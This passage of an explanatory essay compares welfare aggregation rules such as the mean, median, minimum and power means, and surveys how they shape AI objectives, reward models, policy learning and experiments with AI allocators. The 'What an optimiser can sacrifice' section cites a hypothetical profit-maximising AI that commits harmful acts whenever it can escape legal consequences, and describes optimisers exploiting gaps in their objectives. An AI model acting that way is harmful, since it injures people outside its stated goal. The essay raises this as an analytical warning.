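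| Sum of scores | | **2.4** | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Median score | | 0.4 | **0.6** | 0.3 |
| Lowest score | | 0 | 0 | **0.3** |

Jacobs's method selects the mean, although three of the five people prefer the median. Ann and Ben win because they care more, so the method doesn't always select what most people want. It also requires a planner to compare the strength of different people's preferences, the same measurement problem that made the mean difficult to use. If people report their own strength of feeling, each has a reason to claim a 1.

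Adding up the scores is already an aggregation rule. A planner who adds them will choose the mean, one who compares median scores will choose the median, and one who compares the lowest scores will choose the minimum. Each rule comes out best by its own standard, so that result is no reason to prefer it.

Jacobs would put further disagreements to a vote too. For instance, if the total beats the average by 70% to 30%, people could vote on whether to follow the total always or only 70% of the time. They could also vote on how to count the scores, but that vote would need a counting method too. Either the votes on counting methods would never end, or the last one would rely on a method that no vote had approved.

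Voting by ranking the rules avoids having to compare how strongly people prefer them, but majority preferences can then form a cycle, as comparisons by median gain did with three policies. Suppose one person ranks the rules mean, median, minimum, another ranks them median, minimum, mean, and a third ranks them minimum, mean, median. Each rule then loses to another by two votes to one.

The regress matters less when people nearly agree. If Dan and Eve came to share Ann's view, the sum, the median score and a majority vote would all select the mean. If everyone agreed, the method of counting wouldn't matter. The experiments suggest that people may nearly agree on whether to have a floor, but not on how high to set it.

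### Legitimacy and the minority

One reply to the regress is that a procedure can be legitimate without proof that it is correct. It is legitimate if people have good reason to treat its results as binding even when they disagree with them. Voters who lose an election usually accept the result because they had an equal say, could argue their case and can try again. They don't need proof that majority rule is the best way to combine votes. On this view, a society can end the regress by choosing between the mean and the minimum with a procedure whose results its members have reason to accept.

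Agreement or a vote gives a planner permission to apply the chosen rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. A court's verdict can likewise be legitimate even when it convicts an innocent person. Someone who voted to maximise the minimum can accept that the planner should maximise the mean and still argue that this rule is unjust.

A minority may reasonably object to a vote for reasons beyond having lost the argument. Suppose the only options are policies B and D, and each of the eleven people would hold the same rank under both. Six would be better off under B and five under D, so a self-interested majority chooses B. The five then live at a happiness level of 0 or 1 instead of 4. Their equal votes did not protect them, and if the majority makes the median the permanent rule, they may keep losing. A promise that they can try again would help them little if they can expect to be in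 the minority every time.

Requiring unanimity gives each of the five a veto. But a veto also protects the outcome that follows if they don't all agree, and it gives the most bargaining power to those who would be comfortable with it. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, failure to agree meant a random distribution, which favoured no one in advance. In an existing society, disagreement usually leaves things as they are, which suits the people who are already well off.

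A constitution could instead guarantee a minimum that no majority can take away. A guaranteed minimum of 4 would have ruled out B in the vote between B and D. This addresses the concern about the five, but it also settles part of the question that the vote was supposed to decide. Whoever writes the constitution has to choose the level of the minimum, and the students in Manitoba and Warsaw differed most on what it should be.

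Voting behind a veil would give everyone a reason to consider the five, but real voters know much about their own prospects. Weidinger and colleagues' second study offers some evidence about what people accept once they have this knowledge. Most participants who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged stood by that choice when it was at their own expense, but there was no similar majority among those who had chosen the largest harvest. If legitimacy depends on whether the losers can accept the result, this favours rules that protect the worst off. However, the participants were giving up only a small hypothetical bonus, and people with more to lose may be less willing.

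Some of the people affected by the rule can't vote. Young children and people with severe dementia depend on others to represent them, and people who are not yet born can't object to a rule that gives their happiness little weight. If voters choose between the mean and the total, they also help to decide how many people will be born.

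## How the choice enters an AI system's objective

Once a society has agreed on a rule, someone still has to write it into the AI system's objective function. Whoever writes that function also decides how to combine the happiness of everyone affected.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues for what he calls utilitarian ethics for AI. He argues that a utility function can express any complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, and that without such a ranking a system may have no best outcome to choose. But such a function need not add up anyone's happiness. If there are only finitely many outcomes, as Hibbard recommends assuming, a utility function can express even leximin by numbering the outcomes from worst to best. His argument therefore supports giving a system a ranking, but not any particular one. He also discusses building Rawls's theory of justice into AI designs.

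Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes into account everyone it affects. A recommendation system that keeps users engaged, as its owner wants, but polarises politics is only directly aligned. They use a social welfare function as an ideal benchmark for social alignment, giving the sum and the minimum of individuals' welfare as examples.

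In practice, they expect people to agree on only some comparisons, and would require a system to respect those. In the shared example, if everyone keeps the same rank, all eleven people do better under D than under E, so the system should reject E. It has no instruction for choosing between A and D, because seven people do better under A and four under D.

Korinek and Balwit suggest accepting near-universal agreement as enough to settle more comparisons. This could allow a large majority to sacrifice a few people, as in Wolfram's case, where 99 people gain and one loses badly. Preferences that nearly everyone shares can also form a cycle. If ten people rank ten options in the same circular order but each starts at a different option, nine people prefer each option to the next, and nine prefer the last to the first.

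### A model of an AI government

Berdoz and Wattenhofer give a mathematical definition of alignment for an AI system that makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates. Their model has four parts:

1. Each person has a utility for every possible state of society, between a fixed minimum and maximum.
2. A power mean, *W*_*q*, combines the utilities in a state into one number.
3. Each action leads to various new states with various probabilities. The reward for an action is the expected value of *W*_*q* in the new state.
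4. Later rewards count for less. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1.

A system is aligned if it always takes actions that maximise the expected value of *W*_*q*(*s*₁) + γ*W*_*q*(*s*₂) + γ²*W*_*q*(*s*₃) + …, where *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the successive states.

This definition depends on *q*. Given a choice between only A and D, either of which would last forever, an aligned system would choose A when *q* is 1 and D when *q* is −1. A proof that the system is aligned therefore doesn't show that *q* was chosen well.

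The model also specifies the order in which the system combines people, chances and times. The system calculates *W*_*q* in each possible state and then takes the expected value. When *q* is below 1, this is Fleurbaey's version of prioritarianism. With *q* at ½, the system would refuse only the gamble that leaves Carlie and Dave unequal.

If an AI system combines people's happiness within each period before combining periods, it doesn't account for whether the same person is always worse off. Suppose two people in one society take turns being at 10 and 2, while in another society one person is always at 10 and the other always at 2. *W*_*q* is the same in every period in both societies, so the system ranks them equally whatever the value of *q*. Yet in the second society one person has a much worse life than the other. A planner who cared about lifetimes would have to combine each person's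 periods first.

### What the proof guarantees

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a policy probably approximately aligned if it has a high probability of coming within a chosen distance of the best achievable total. They prove that such policies exist, under certain conditions, by constructing one. The system uses a world model, which estimates how actions change society, to generate possible next states for each action. It asks a sample of people how good those states would be for them and calculates *W*_*q* from their answers. It repeats this process from each new state for a limited number of steps, then takes the action with the highest estimated total.

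The guarantee requires an extremely accurate world model. The proof requires a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If γ is 0.95 and the policy may fall short by a tenth of the range between the best and worst possible totals, the divergence must be below about eight billionths. A model that gave a fair coin a 50.01% chance of landing heads would exceed this limit. Berdoz and Wattenhofer think such policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions.

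The proof takes *q* as given, but its value affects how many people the system must ask. In a very large society where utilities range from 1 to 10, the proof's bounds require about 400 times as many respondents for the harmonic mean as for the ordinary mean. These bounds are cautious, so a smaller sample might be enough. The minimum is even harder to estimate, because asking 1% of the population has a 99% chance of missing a single worst-off person. The theorems therefore exclude the minimum and the maximum. The median would be easier to estimate, though that doesn't make it fairer. The middle answer from 1,000 randomly chosen people usually falls within about three percentage points of the population's 50th percentile.

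For less accurate world models, Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose a filter that could restrict any AI system, including one built on a language model. The filter blocks actions likely to lead to a "destructive" state, from which no policy could bring expected welfare up to a chosen floor. Which states count as destructive also depends on *q*. Suppose the floor is equivalent to a score of 5 in every period, and B and D would each last forever whatever the system did next. Ignoring estimation error, a filter that used the mean would allow B, which scores 5.09, and block D, which scores 4.82. With *q* at −1, B would score 0, so the filter would block it for any positive floor.

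### The assumptions that exclude the median

Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that power means cover every rule that satisfies their conditions, given "additional small technical assumptions", for which they cite Cousins's *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021). The table tests four rules against all of Cousins's conditions except one that follows from the condition in the fifth row.

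| Condition | Mean | Minimum | Median | Gini weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If anyone gains and nobody loses, the score rises | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| It doesn't matter who has which level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Very small changes in levels cannot overturn a definite ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking | Yes | No | No | No |
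| Multiplying every level by a number multiplies the score by it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If everyone is at 1, the score is 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The median fails two substantive conditions, strong Pareto and separability (the first and fourth rows). Buchak rejects separability for moral reasons, and it is the only condition here that excludes the Gini weights. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's own conditions include neither strong Pareto nor separability, so they allow the median when levels of happiness are comparable.

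The minimum fails the same two conditions as the median. Cousins's theorem yields only power means with a finite *q*, and the minimum is the limit as *q* falls towards −∞. A designer therefore can't use these conditions to reject the median while keeping the minimum. To separate them, the designer could add another moral requirement, that an equalising transfer never lower the score. Such a transfer can lower the median, as in policy B, but not the minimum.

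### Rules that nobody announced

Designers often adopt a rule without discussing it. A classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories, is usually trained to be right as often as possible. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that accuracy is a social welfare function. It gives everyone a utility of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one, and takes the mean. Suppose 90% of people belong to a majority. A classifier that is right for 95% of the majority and 50% of the minority has an accuracy of 90.5%, so it scores higher than one that is right for 90% of both groups.

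Accuracy can also be a poor measure of what people gain. In one of Rosenfeld and Xu's examples, a school uses a classifier to predict which students would pass an exam with extra help. Choosing students this way increases the number who pass but doesn't account for how much each student would benefit from passing.

Rosenfeld and Xu want designers to make the choice explicit. Their main formula gives each person's utility a weight that depends on characteristics such as income. Such weights can favour a disadvantaged group, but they can't express a general dislike of inequality. Suppose a planner prefers two people at 5 to either 2 and 8 or 8 and 2. The scores of the two unequal outcomes average to the score of the equal one whatever fixed weights the planner uses, so at least one unequal outcome scores at least as high as the equal one.

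A designer who has chosen a rule must also decide whether to apply it to benefits or harms. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 1% of one group and 3% of another, so it is right for 99% and 97%. The choice doesn't matter for the mean, because minimising errors also maximises correct predictions. But minimising the power mean of the error rates with *q* = 2 gives a small improvement for the worse-served group three times as much weight as an equal one for the other group, while maximising the geometric mean of the accuracy rates gives it only about 2% more.

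Cousins recommends minimising "malfare", a measure of harm, when a system works with losses. In this framework, each group's loss is the average loss of its members. This makes the worst-served group much easier to identify than the worst-off person, but it can hide someone who fares very badly in a group that does well on average.

### What preference comparisons add up to

According to Rosenfeld and Xu, most research on aligning language models treats the task as maximising a single numerical reward. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. If they pool these choices, the result can differ from that of every rule discussed so far. The table gives the happiness that two groups would get from three answers. The last column shows how often each answer wins when everyone compares every pair.

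| Answer | Happiness of 60% of people | Happiness of 40% of people | Mean | Median | Minimum | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | **7.6** | **10** | **4** | 60% |
| Y | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 2 | 2 | **70%** |
| Z | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

A standard reward model gives each answer a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often people will prefer one answer to the other. If every pair appears equally often, training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted share of wins matches its actual share. The scores therefore rank answers by their share of wins. A Borda count, a voting method in which an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option, gives the same ranking.

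Y gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to Z. Yet X has the highest mean, median and minimum, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. The trained model would predict that about 58% of people prefer Y to X, although only 40% do. Without Z in the data, X would get the highest score. So the outcome depends on which other answers people compared, as well as how happy each answer would make them.

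Actual reward models may not follow the Borda count exactly, because they generalise across many questions and rarely see every pair equally often. They can also give some people more weight than others. If a developer averages over conversations instead of users, someone with a hundred conversations counts a hundred times as much as someone with one.

### When to ask the user

A request to a language model usually leaves some details open, so the system has to guess or ask the user. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) warn in *When to Ask a Question* that such guesses may favour majority tastes. In their model, each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite typical tastes. Each preference differs from the group's with probability *p*. A user's utility is *n* minus one for each question asked and each wrong guess.

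For example, let *n* be 10 and *p* be 0.1, and suppose 80% of users belong to the larger group. If the system asks nothing, it guesses the larger group's tastes. If it asks one question, it guesses the tastes of whichever group the answer suggests.

| | No question | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility in the larger group | 9 | 7.38 |
| Average utility in the smaller group | 1 | 7.38 |
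| Mean across all users | **7.40** | 7.38 |
| Median across all users | **9** | 8 |

A designer who maximises the mean would not ask the question, because not asking raises the overall mean by 0.02, even though it leaves the smaller group at 1. A designer who maximises the median would not ask it either. A designer who wants the worse-off group to do as well as possible would ask it.

Park and colleagues likewise conclude that aversion to inequality can justify asking more. But more questions don't always help. In this example, a second question would lower the averages to 7.14 in the larger group and 5.98 in the smaller one. Each question takes a point off every user's score, and if the two answers conflict, the system goes back to guessing that the user has the larger group's tastes.

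### Learning who should get a treatment

In policy learning, a system uses data on past recipients to decide who should get a treatment, such as a drug or a job-training course. The usual objective is to maximise the mean outcome, so the system treats a group if the average effect on its members is positive. Researchers have also developed methods for other objectives.

*Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Liu and Kennedy, 2021) compares three objectives using an invented training programme. Training makes no difference to graduates, who are half the population. Without training, non-graduates' incomes change by about 0. With training, 20% of them gain about 22 and 80% lose about 5, an average gain of 0.4. The table shows whether the system would train non-graduates when graduates' incomes rise by about 9 and when they fall by about 4.

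| Objective | Graduates gain 9 | Graduates lose 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome | Train | Train |
| Median outcome in the whole population | Train | Don't train |
| Median outcome within each group | Don't train | Don't train |

With the population median, the decision about non-graduates changes even when only the graduates' outcomes change. When graduates do well, non-graduates make up the bottom half of the population, so losses among them don't lower the median. The 20% who benefit overtake most graduates and raise the median from about 4.5 to 8.2. When graduates do badly, untrained non-graduates make up most of the top half. Training makes most of them worse off and lowers the median by about three points.

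Liu and Kennedy consider this unfair, though they say they use the word loosely. They propose treating each group only if treatment raises its own median, and measuring the whole policy by the average of the group medians. Each group's treatment then doesn't depend on how other groups respond. But a minority's losses within a group still don't count, and drawing the groups differently could change who gets treated.

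*Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (Cui and Han, 2025) uses a quantile of individual gains within each group instead of comparing levels. At the 50% quantile, the system treats a group if at least half its members benefit, as in a majority vote where everyone votes for whatever helps them. At the 10% quantile, it treats the group only if no more than a tenth of its members lose. Cui and Han call a planner with a low quantile prudent and one with a high quantile negligent. In the training example, about 80% of non-graduates lose, so only a planner with a quantile of about 80% or more would train them.

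A low quantile protects more people from harm but gives little information about how badly the treatment may harm the rest. It also requires information that even a perfect trial doesn't provide. Suppose treated and untreated people have the same distribution of happiness, with a third at 1, a third at 2 and a third at 3. The treatment may change nobody's happiness, or it may raise two-thirds of people by one point and lower the others by two. Cui and Han therefore consider every pattern of individual gains that fits the data, and choose the policy that limits how far the planner could fall short of the best decision.

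Using the mean is not technically necessary. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers (2025), in *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets*, show how to evaluate small policy changes in markets such as school admissions, including their effects on other participants. They present the method using average outcomes, but say it also works for quantiles and the Gini coefficient.

Replacing each person's outcome with its influence function changes the objective. This function measures how much the overall score changes when slightly more people have that outcome. For the median, it takes one value for everyone above the median and a lower value for everyone below. If the median is 6, a small reform that lifts a few people from 0 to 5 therefore adds nothing to the score.

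### What an optimiser can sacrifice

Hibbard imagines a company telling its AI system to maximise profits. The system commits harmful acts whenever it can avoid the legal consequences, because the harm isn't part of its instructions. An aggregation rule leaves a similar gap wherever someone can lose happiness without lowering the score. A strong optimiser searches many options, so it is more likely to find a policy that exploits such a gap for even a tiny gain in the score.

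The table shows, for each rule, how many of policy A's 68 points could disappear without making the policy worse under that rule. It assumes that levels are whole numbers and can't fall below 0.

| Rule | Points that could disappear | What the rule leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or total | 0 | An equal distribution, since moving points between people is free |
| Gini weights | 0 | The worse off, if others gain enough |
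| Geometric or harmonic mean | 0 | Everyone else, once one person is at 0 |
| Leximin | 0 | The better off, whenever their loss brings any gain to someone lower down |
| Average of the worst-off half | 16 | Happiness above the middle person's level |
| Median | 32 | Everyone below the middle, and happiness above the middle person's level |
| Number of people at 5 or above | 33 | Everyone below 5, and happiness above 5 |
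| 10% quantile | 38 | The worst-off person, and happiness above 3 |
| Minimum | 46 | Happiness above the worst-off person's level |
| Mode | 51 | Most people outside the largest group |
| Smallest standard deviation | 68 | All happiness |

People can still be made worse off when the second column shows a zero. A system that maximises the mean could take both points from the person at 2 and give them to the person at 8 without changing the score. A floor of 2 would prevent that transfer, but the system could still let the person at 5 fall to 2 if that raised the person at 6 to 9.

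## What AI systems did under different welfare objectives

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers gave AI systems stated welfare objectives in a simulated economy, a game with paid players, a health programme and the training of language models. LinkedIn also measured inequality in tests of its products. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly asked language models to divide resources and checked which rule the results fit.

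### Taxes in a simulated economy

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained an AI planner to set income taxes for four or ten AI agents. The agents gather and trade wood and stone, and earn coins by building houses. Each agent learns to maximise a utility that rises with its coins, by slightly less with each extra coin, and falls with its labour. The planner sets tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the agents. The agents and the planner keep adapting to each other over a billion steps of training.

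Zheng and colleagues tried two objectives. They call one utilitarian, but it weights each agent's utility by the inverse of its income, so an agent with a quarter of another's income counts four times as much. The other is equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is total income and equality is 1 minus an adjusted Gini coefficient. With four agents, this product equals the sum of their incomes weighted by 2, 1⅓, ⅔ and 0, from poorest to richest. The score stays the same if only the richest agent's income rises, so the objective fails the strong Pareto condition. It also doesn't account for how hard anyone works.

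The main comparison was with a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which uses the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. With four agents, the AI planner beat the formula by over 8% on weighted utility and over 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

Saez's formula always scored higher than a version of the American federal income tax on weighted utility, but often lower on equality times productivity. The AI planner's tax schedules were similar under both objectives with four agents but diverged with ten, where overall rates were lower when the planner maximised equality times productivity.

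The AI planner's advantage over Saez's tax formula depends more on the simulated economy than on the objective. When a high tax leads the best builder to buy less wood and stone, the poorer agents who sell these materials earn less, and the formula leaves out such effects. Agents also learned to move income between years to pay less tax.

An earlier version of the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), included a test with people recruited on Amazon's crowdworking site. In simulation, the AI policy improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the alternatives. With human participants, the trade-off was similar to that under Saez's formula, though income-weighted welfare was higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax policies depends on the chosen welfare function and on the assumption that people respond only in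 ways the model includes. Real taxpayers could, for example, move abroad.

### A rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let voters choose the objective. Four players each receive coins every round and decide how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among them. One player always receives 10 coins, and the other three all receive the same amount, which is 10 or fewer. After ten rounds under each of two rules, players vote for the one they want to play under again. A rule's chance of being used equals its share of the votes, so nobody gains by voting tactically.

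Training an AI system on live games would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed and voted. They then trained the system to win the votes of these simulated players, and tested the resulting rule against three standard rules on 2,508 new participants. The table shows how each standard rule works when one player has 10 coins and the other three have 2 each and contribute everything.

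| Rule for sharing the fund | Richest player's coins after contributing all | Richest player's coins after contributing none | Each other player's coins in these two cases | Vote for the AI-designed rule against this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.4 | 12.4 | 6.4 and 2.4 | 66% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 16 | 10 | 3.2 and 3.2 | 61% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 6.4 | 10 | 6.4 and 3.2 | 54.5% |

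The third rule treats a poor player who gives everything as generously as a rich player who does the same, but the rich player does better by giving nothing. The AI-designed rule was similar, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Its lead over the third rule was small, and in the most unequal games it won only 47.4% of the vote, which could differ from half by chance.

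Koster and colleagues also trained a second system with the same objective, but on simulated players who simply maximised their own earnings. Of 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the original system's rule to the second system's. When players started with unequal amounts, the second system gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left the group with less. Because the objective was unchanged, the result came from how well each system had modelled human behaviour.

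The AI-designed rule also won 63.3% of votes against 61 people who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Winning votes is different from making players happy, because the objective can favour a rule that gives three players a small gain and the fourth a large loss. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger to minorities and suggest changing the objective to protect them. They think the danger was less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players were the majority. The following year, Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to choose an AI assistant's principle directly.

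### Calls to mothers in India

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends mothers weekly automated voice messages with health information, and its health workers can phone a limited number of mothers to encourage them to listen. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn instructions such as "prioritise low-income and older beneficiaries" into reward functions for a system that decides whom to call. They simulated 2,100 beneficiaries over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week.

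The language model wrote 20 candidate reward functions for each instruction. A separate program scored how well each candidate served each of the two groups, then chose the one with the highest sum (the utilitarian rule), product (Nash) or minimum (egalitarian) of the two scores. All three rules belong to the power-mean family.

The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules all did better than letting the language model choose, both on the total gain to the two groups and on the gain to the group that gained less. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules differed greatly on the total but much less on the smaller gain. The Nash rule came slightly behind the utilitarian rule on every measure. Most of the improvement therefore came from using an explicit rule at all. Scores from simulations also led to better choices than scores from a language model.

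If errors leave each score between 90% and 111% of its true value, the chosen function falls at most 19% short of the best available one, measured by the rule in use. The proof requires only that the rule's result never falls when a score rises, and that it doubles when every score doubles. The median meets both conditions, so the guarantee would apply to it too.

However, the rules combine the interests of groups, not individual mothers. The scores measure percentage improvements, so a 10% gain counts the same for a group of 50 as for a group of 1,000, and someone who is both older and poor counts in both groups. Each beneficiary's utility is 1 in a week when she listens a lot and 0 otherwise. Verma and colleagues used real records to estimate how listening changes without calls, but they had too few calls to estimate the effects of calling, so they generated those effects artificially.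 The experiment can show how the selection rules behave, but not whether any of them would improve mothers' health or happiness.

### Combining criteria instead of people

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained separate reward models to score a language model's answers on twelve criteria, including factuality, empathy and conciseness. He compared seven ways of combining the scores into one reward: a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, a low quantile, the median, the geometric mean, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

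All seven produced better models than a single reward model did, but Williams found the differences among them "indistinguishable from noise". He notes that Bakker and colleagues made a similar observation about welfare functions in 2022, in a quite different set-up.

One likely reason is that the criteria often agree. An answer that scores higher than another on all twelve also has a higher mean, median and minimum, so the rules can disagree only about answers that do well on some criteria and badly on others. The test was also limited, because Williams compared trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and used another language model as the judge.

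We would learn little about maximising the median in a society even from a clear result in Williams's experiment. Ignoring a low score for conciseness may produce a long-winded answer, but it doesn't sacrifice anybody, whereas policy B leaves five people at 0 or 1.

### Inequality in LinkedIn's product tests

LinkedIn has applied Atkinson's measure of inequality to real users. Companies usually test a new feature by giving it to some users and comparing their average activity with that of users who don't have it. In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) also compared the inequality within each group, in thousands of experiments over more than a year.

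To choose the degree of inequality aversion, they ask decision-makers to imagine that half of a site's users will make 95% of a million weekly visits. The decision-makers then give the lowest weekly total they would accept if the split were 70/30 instead. An answer of 900,000 implies a γ of about 0.22, and 600,000 implies about 0.76. Either value would make A the choice in the shared example, and both are far below the median of 10.95 in the English survey on health.

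Each month a team reviewed the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and met the people who ran them. One experiment, which promoted a feature, had no average effect on the rest of the site but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Another told job seekers about new vacancies within minutes. It raised engagement most among members with weaker professional networks, who are less likely to hear about jobs from people they know. Saint-Jacques and colleagues multiplied the published effects by a random number for confidentiality, so the direction of the effects is reliable but their size is not.

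Inequality can rise on this measure even when nobody loses. Suppose eight members visit once a week, one visits four times and one ten times, and a feature offered only to the last two raises the four visits to six. With γ at 0.5, inequality between those two falls from 4.8% to 1.6%, but across all ten members it rises from 21% to 23%. Because the two results can differ, LinkedIn calculates the effect on the whole site. Atkinson's own rule still counts the change as an improvement, so a company that rejected every increase in inequality would reject some changes that the rule favours.

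Engagement may also be a poor measure of happiness. LinkedIn found that grouping notifications reduced inequality in engagement, mainly by affecting its most engaged members. If those members visited less as a result, total engagement would fall, even though they might have been glad of fewer interruptions.

### Language models as allocators

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 20 language models to distribute tasks among 12 smaller language models of differing ability over about 100 rounds. The tasks were mathematics problems and questions that required combining several facts. Shi and colleagues treat each task as a job opportunity that benefits whichever model receives it. They score each of the 20 models by multiplying 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the task distribution by the number of correct answers per unit of cost.

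The table compares three of the models with simple strategies that need no language model.

| Allocator | Equality of tasks | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | **0.96** | 38.9 | **36.5** |
| Whoever has performed best so far | 0.25 | **122.2** | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
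| Grok-4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian, because they accept severe inequality for the sake of output. But a planner who cared only about output would have favoured the best performers and earned a return of about 122, whereas no model exceeded 70. Grok-4 distributed tasks less equally than random choice did and gained almost nothing by it.

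Poor allocation explains these results better than a commitment to the total does. Models that ranked high on a popular chatbot leaderboard tended to rely more on the initial ratings than on the recipients' actual performance. The models also kept a history of only the three most recent rounds, while the simple strategies used running totals.

Changing the prompt changed the results considerably. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. In ten of the models, threatening a penalty for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by 6.3. Promising a reward had a similar effect, while moral arguments for fairness raised equality by only 0.02 or 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most to the threat, with equality rising from 0.49 to 0.72. Even with these prompts, no model scored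 as high as the strategy of choosing whoever had received the fewest tasks.

### Dividing goods between people

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compares four language models with people who answered the same questions in a 2007 study. Each question lists what several goods are worth to each of a few people, and respondents give the division they consider fairest. In one example, three goods are worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person, and 35, 40 and 25 to another.

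| Ann receives | Ben receives | Values to Ann and Ben | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and third goods | Second | 80, 40 | Highest total |
| First | Second and third | 45, 65 | Highest minimum |
| First | Second | 45, 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| Third | First | 35, 35 | Equality |

The last two divisions leave one good unused, and the equal one is worse for both people than the division above it.

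People often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did unless it also left nobody envious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed envy-free divisions in 51.1% of its answers, compared with 43.8% for people, but Hosseini and Khanna attribute this to its simple method of trying to give each person the one item they valued most and discarding the rest if necessary.

When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose from a list of divisions, they consistently chose equal ones. Their earlier answers may therefore have been unequal more because equal divisions were hard to find than because the models judged other divisions fairer. Unless explicitly told to be fair, the models mostly maximised the total. All four models' answers changed when the model was one of the recipients, while people's answers showed no statistically significant change.

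Later studies found different results. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared a broad set of models with people on matched questions about what the respondent would consider fair. The models' answers tended to favour stricter standards of fairness than people's did, but were also more self-interested. The answers depended on how the question presented the information, and fine-tuning on existing data did little to bring them closer to people's. The models and questions differ from those in the earlier study, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that language models have become more egalitarian.

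*FairFund-Bench* (2026) tested how 14 models divide money among people in need. The stated cause of a person's need affected the amounts several times more than the largest difference between demographic groups, consistently across models and tasks. A model that divides money this way isn't following a rule based only on levels of happiness, such as maximising the mean or the median. Whether AI systems should consider causes, as people do, is a separate moral question.

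### What stood in for happiness

None of these trials measured happiness itself. The table shows what each one used in its place.

| Trial | What counted | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Coins, and in one objective the cost of labour | Simulated agents |
| Koster and colleagues | Votes | Paid players |
| Verma and colleagues | Weeks of frequent listening | Simulated beneficiaries |
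| Williams | Scores on twelve criteria | Nobody, since the scores describe answers |
| Saint-Jacques and colleagues | Visits, job applications and other activity | LinkedIn members |
| Shi and colleagues | Tasks, and correct answers per unit of cost | Smaller language models |
| Hosseini and Khanna | Stated values of goods | Imaginary people |

A simulation lets researchers change only the objective, so it is the best way to find out whether two objectives lead to different policies. But the programmers decide what makes the simulated agents better off. If their formula doesn't match what makes real people better off, a higher score is not evidence of a better policy.

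In a laboratory game with human players, Koster and colleagues learned that a rich player who feels exploited will stop contributing, which their model of self-interested players had failed to predict. They also asked participants which rule was fairer and which would leave everyone better off, and the answers come closest to a direct report of well-being. But the games lasted less than half an hour and paid at most £8, so they can't show how people would feel after living under a rule for years.

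A company can follow millions of people in their daily lives through a deployed service, but it usually records what matters to its business. LinkedIn could add a question about life satisfaction to its experiments and compare users' answers under two objectives. Researchers would then have to decide whether to compare the mean, the median or the answers of the least satisfied.
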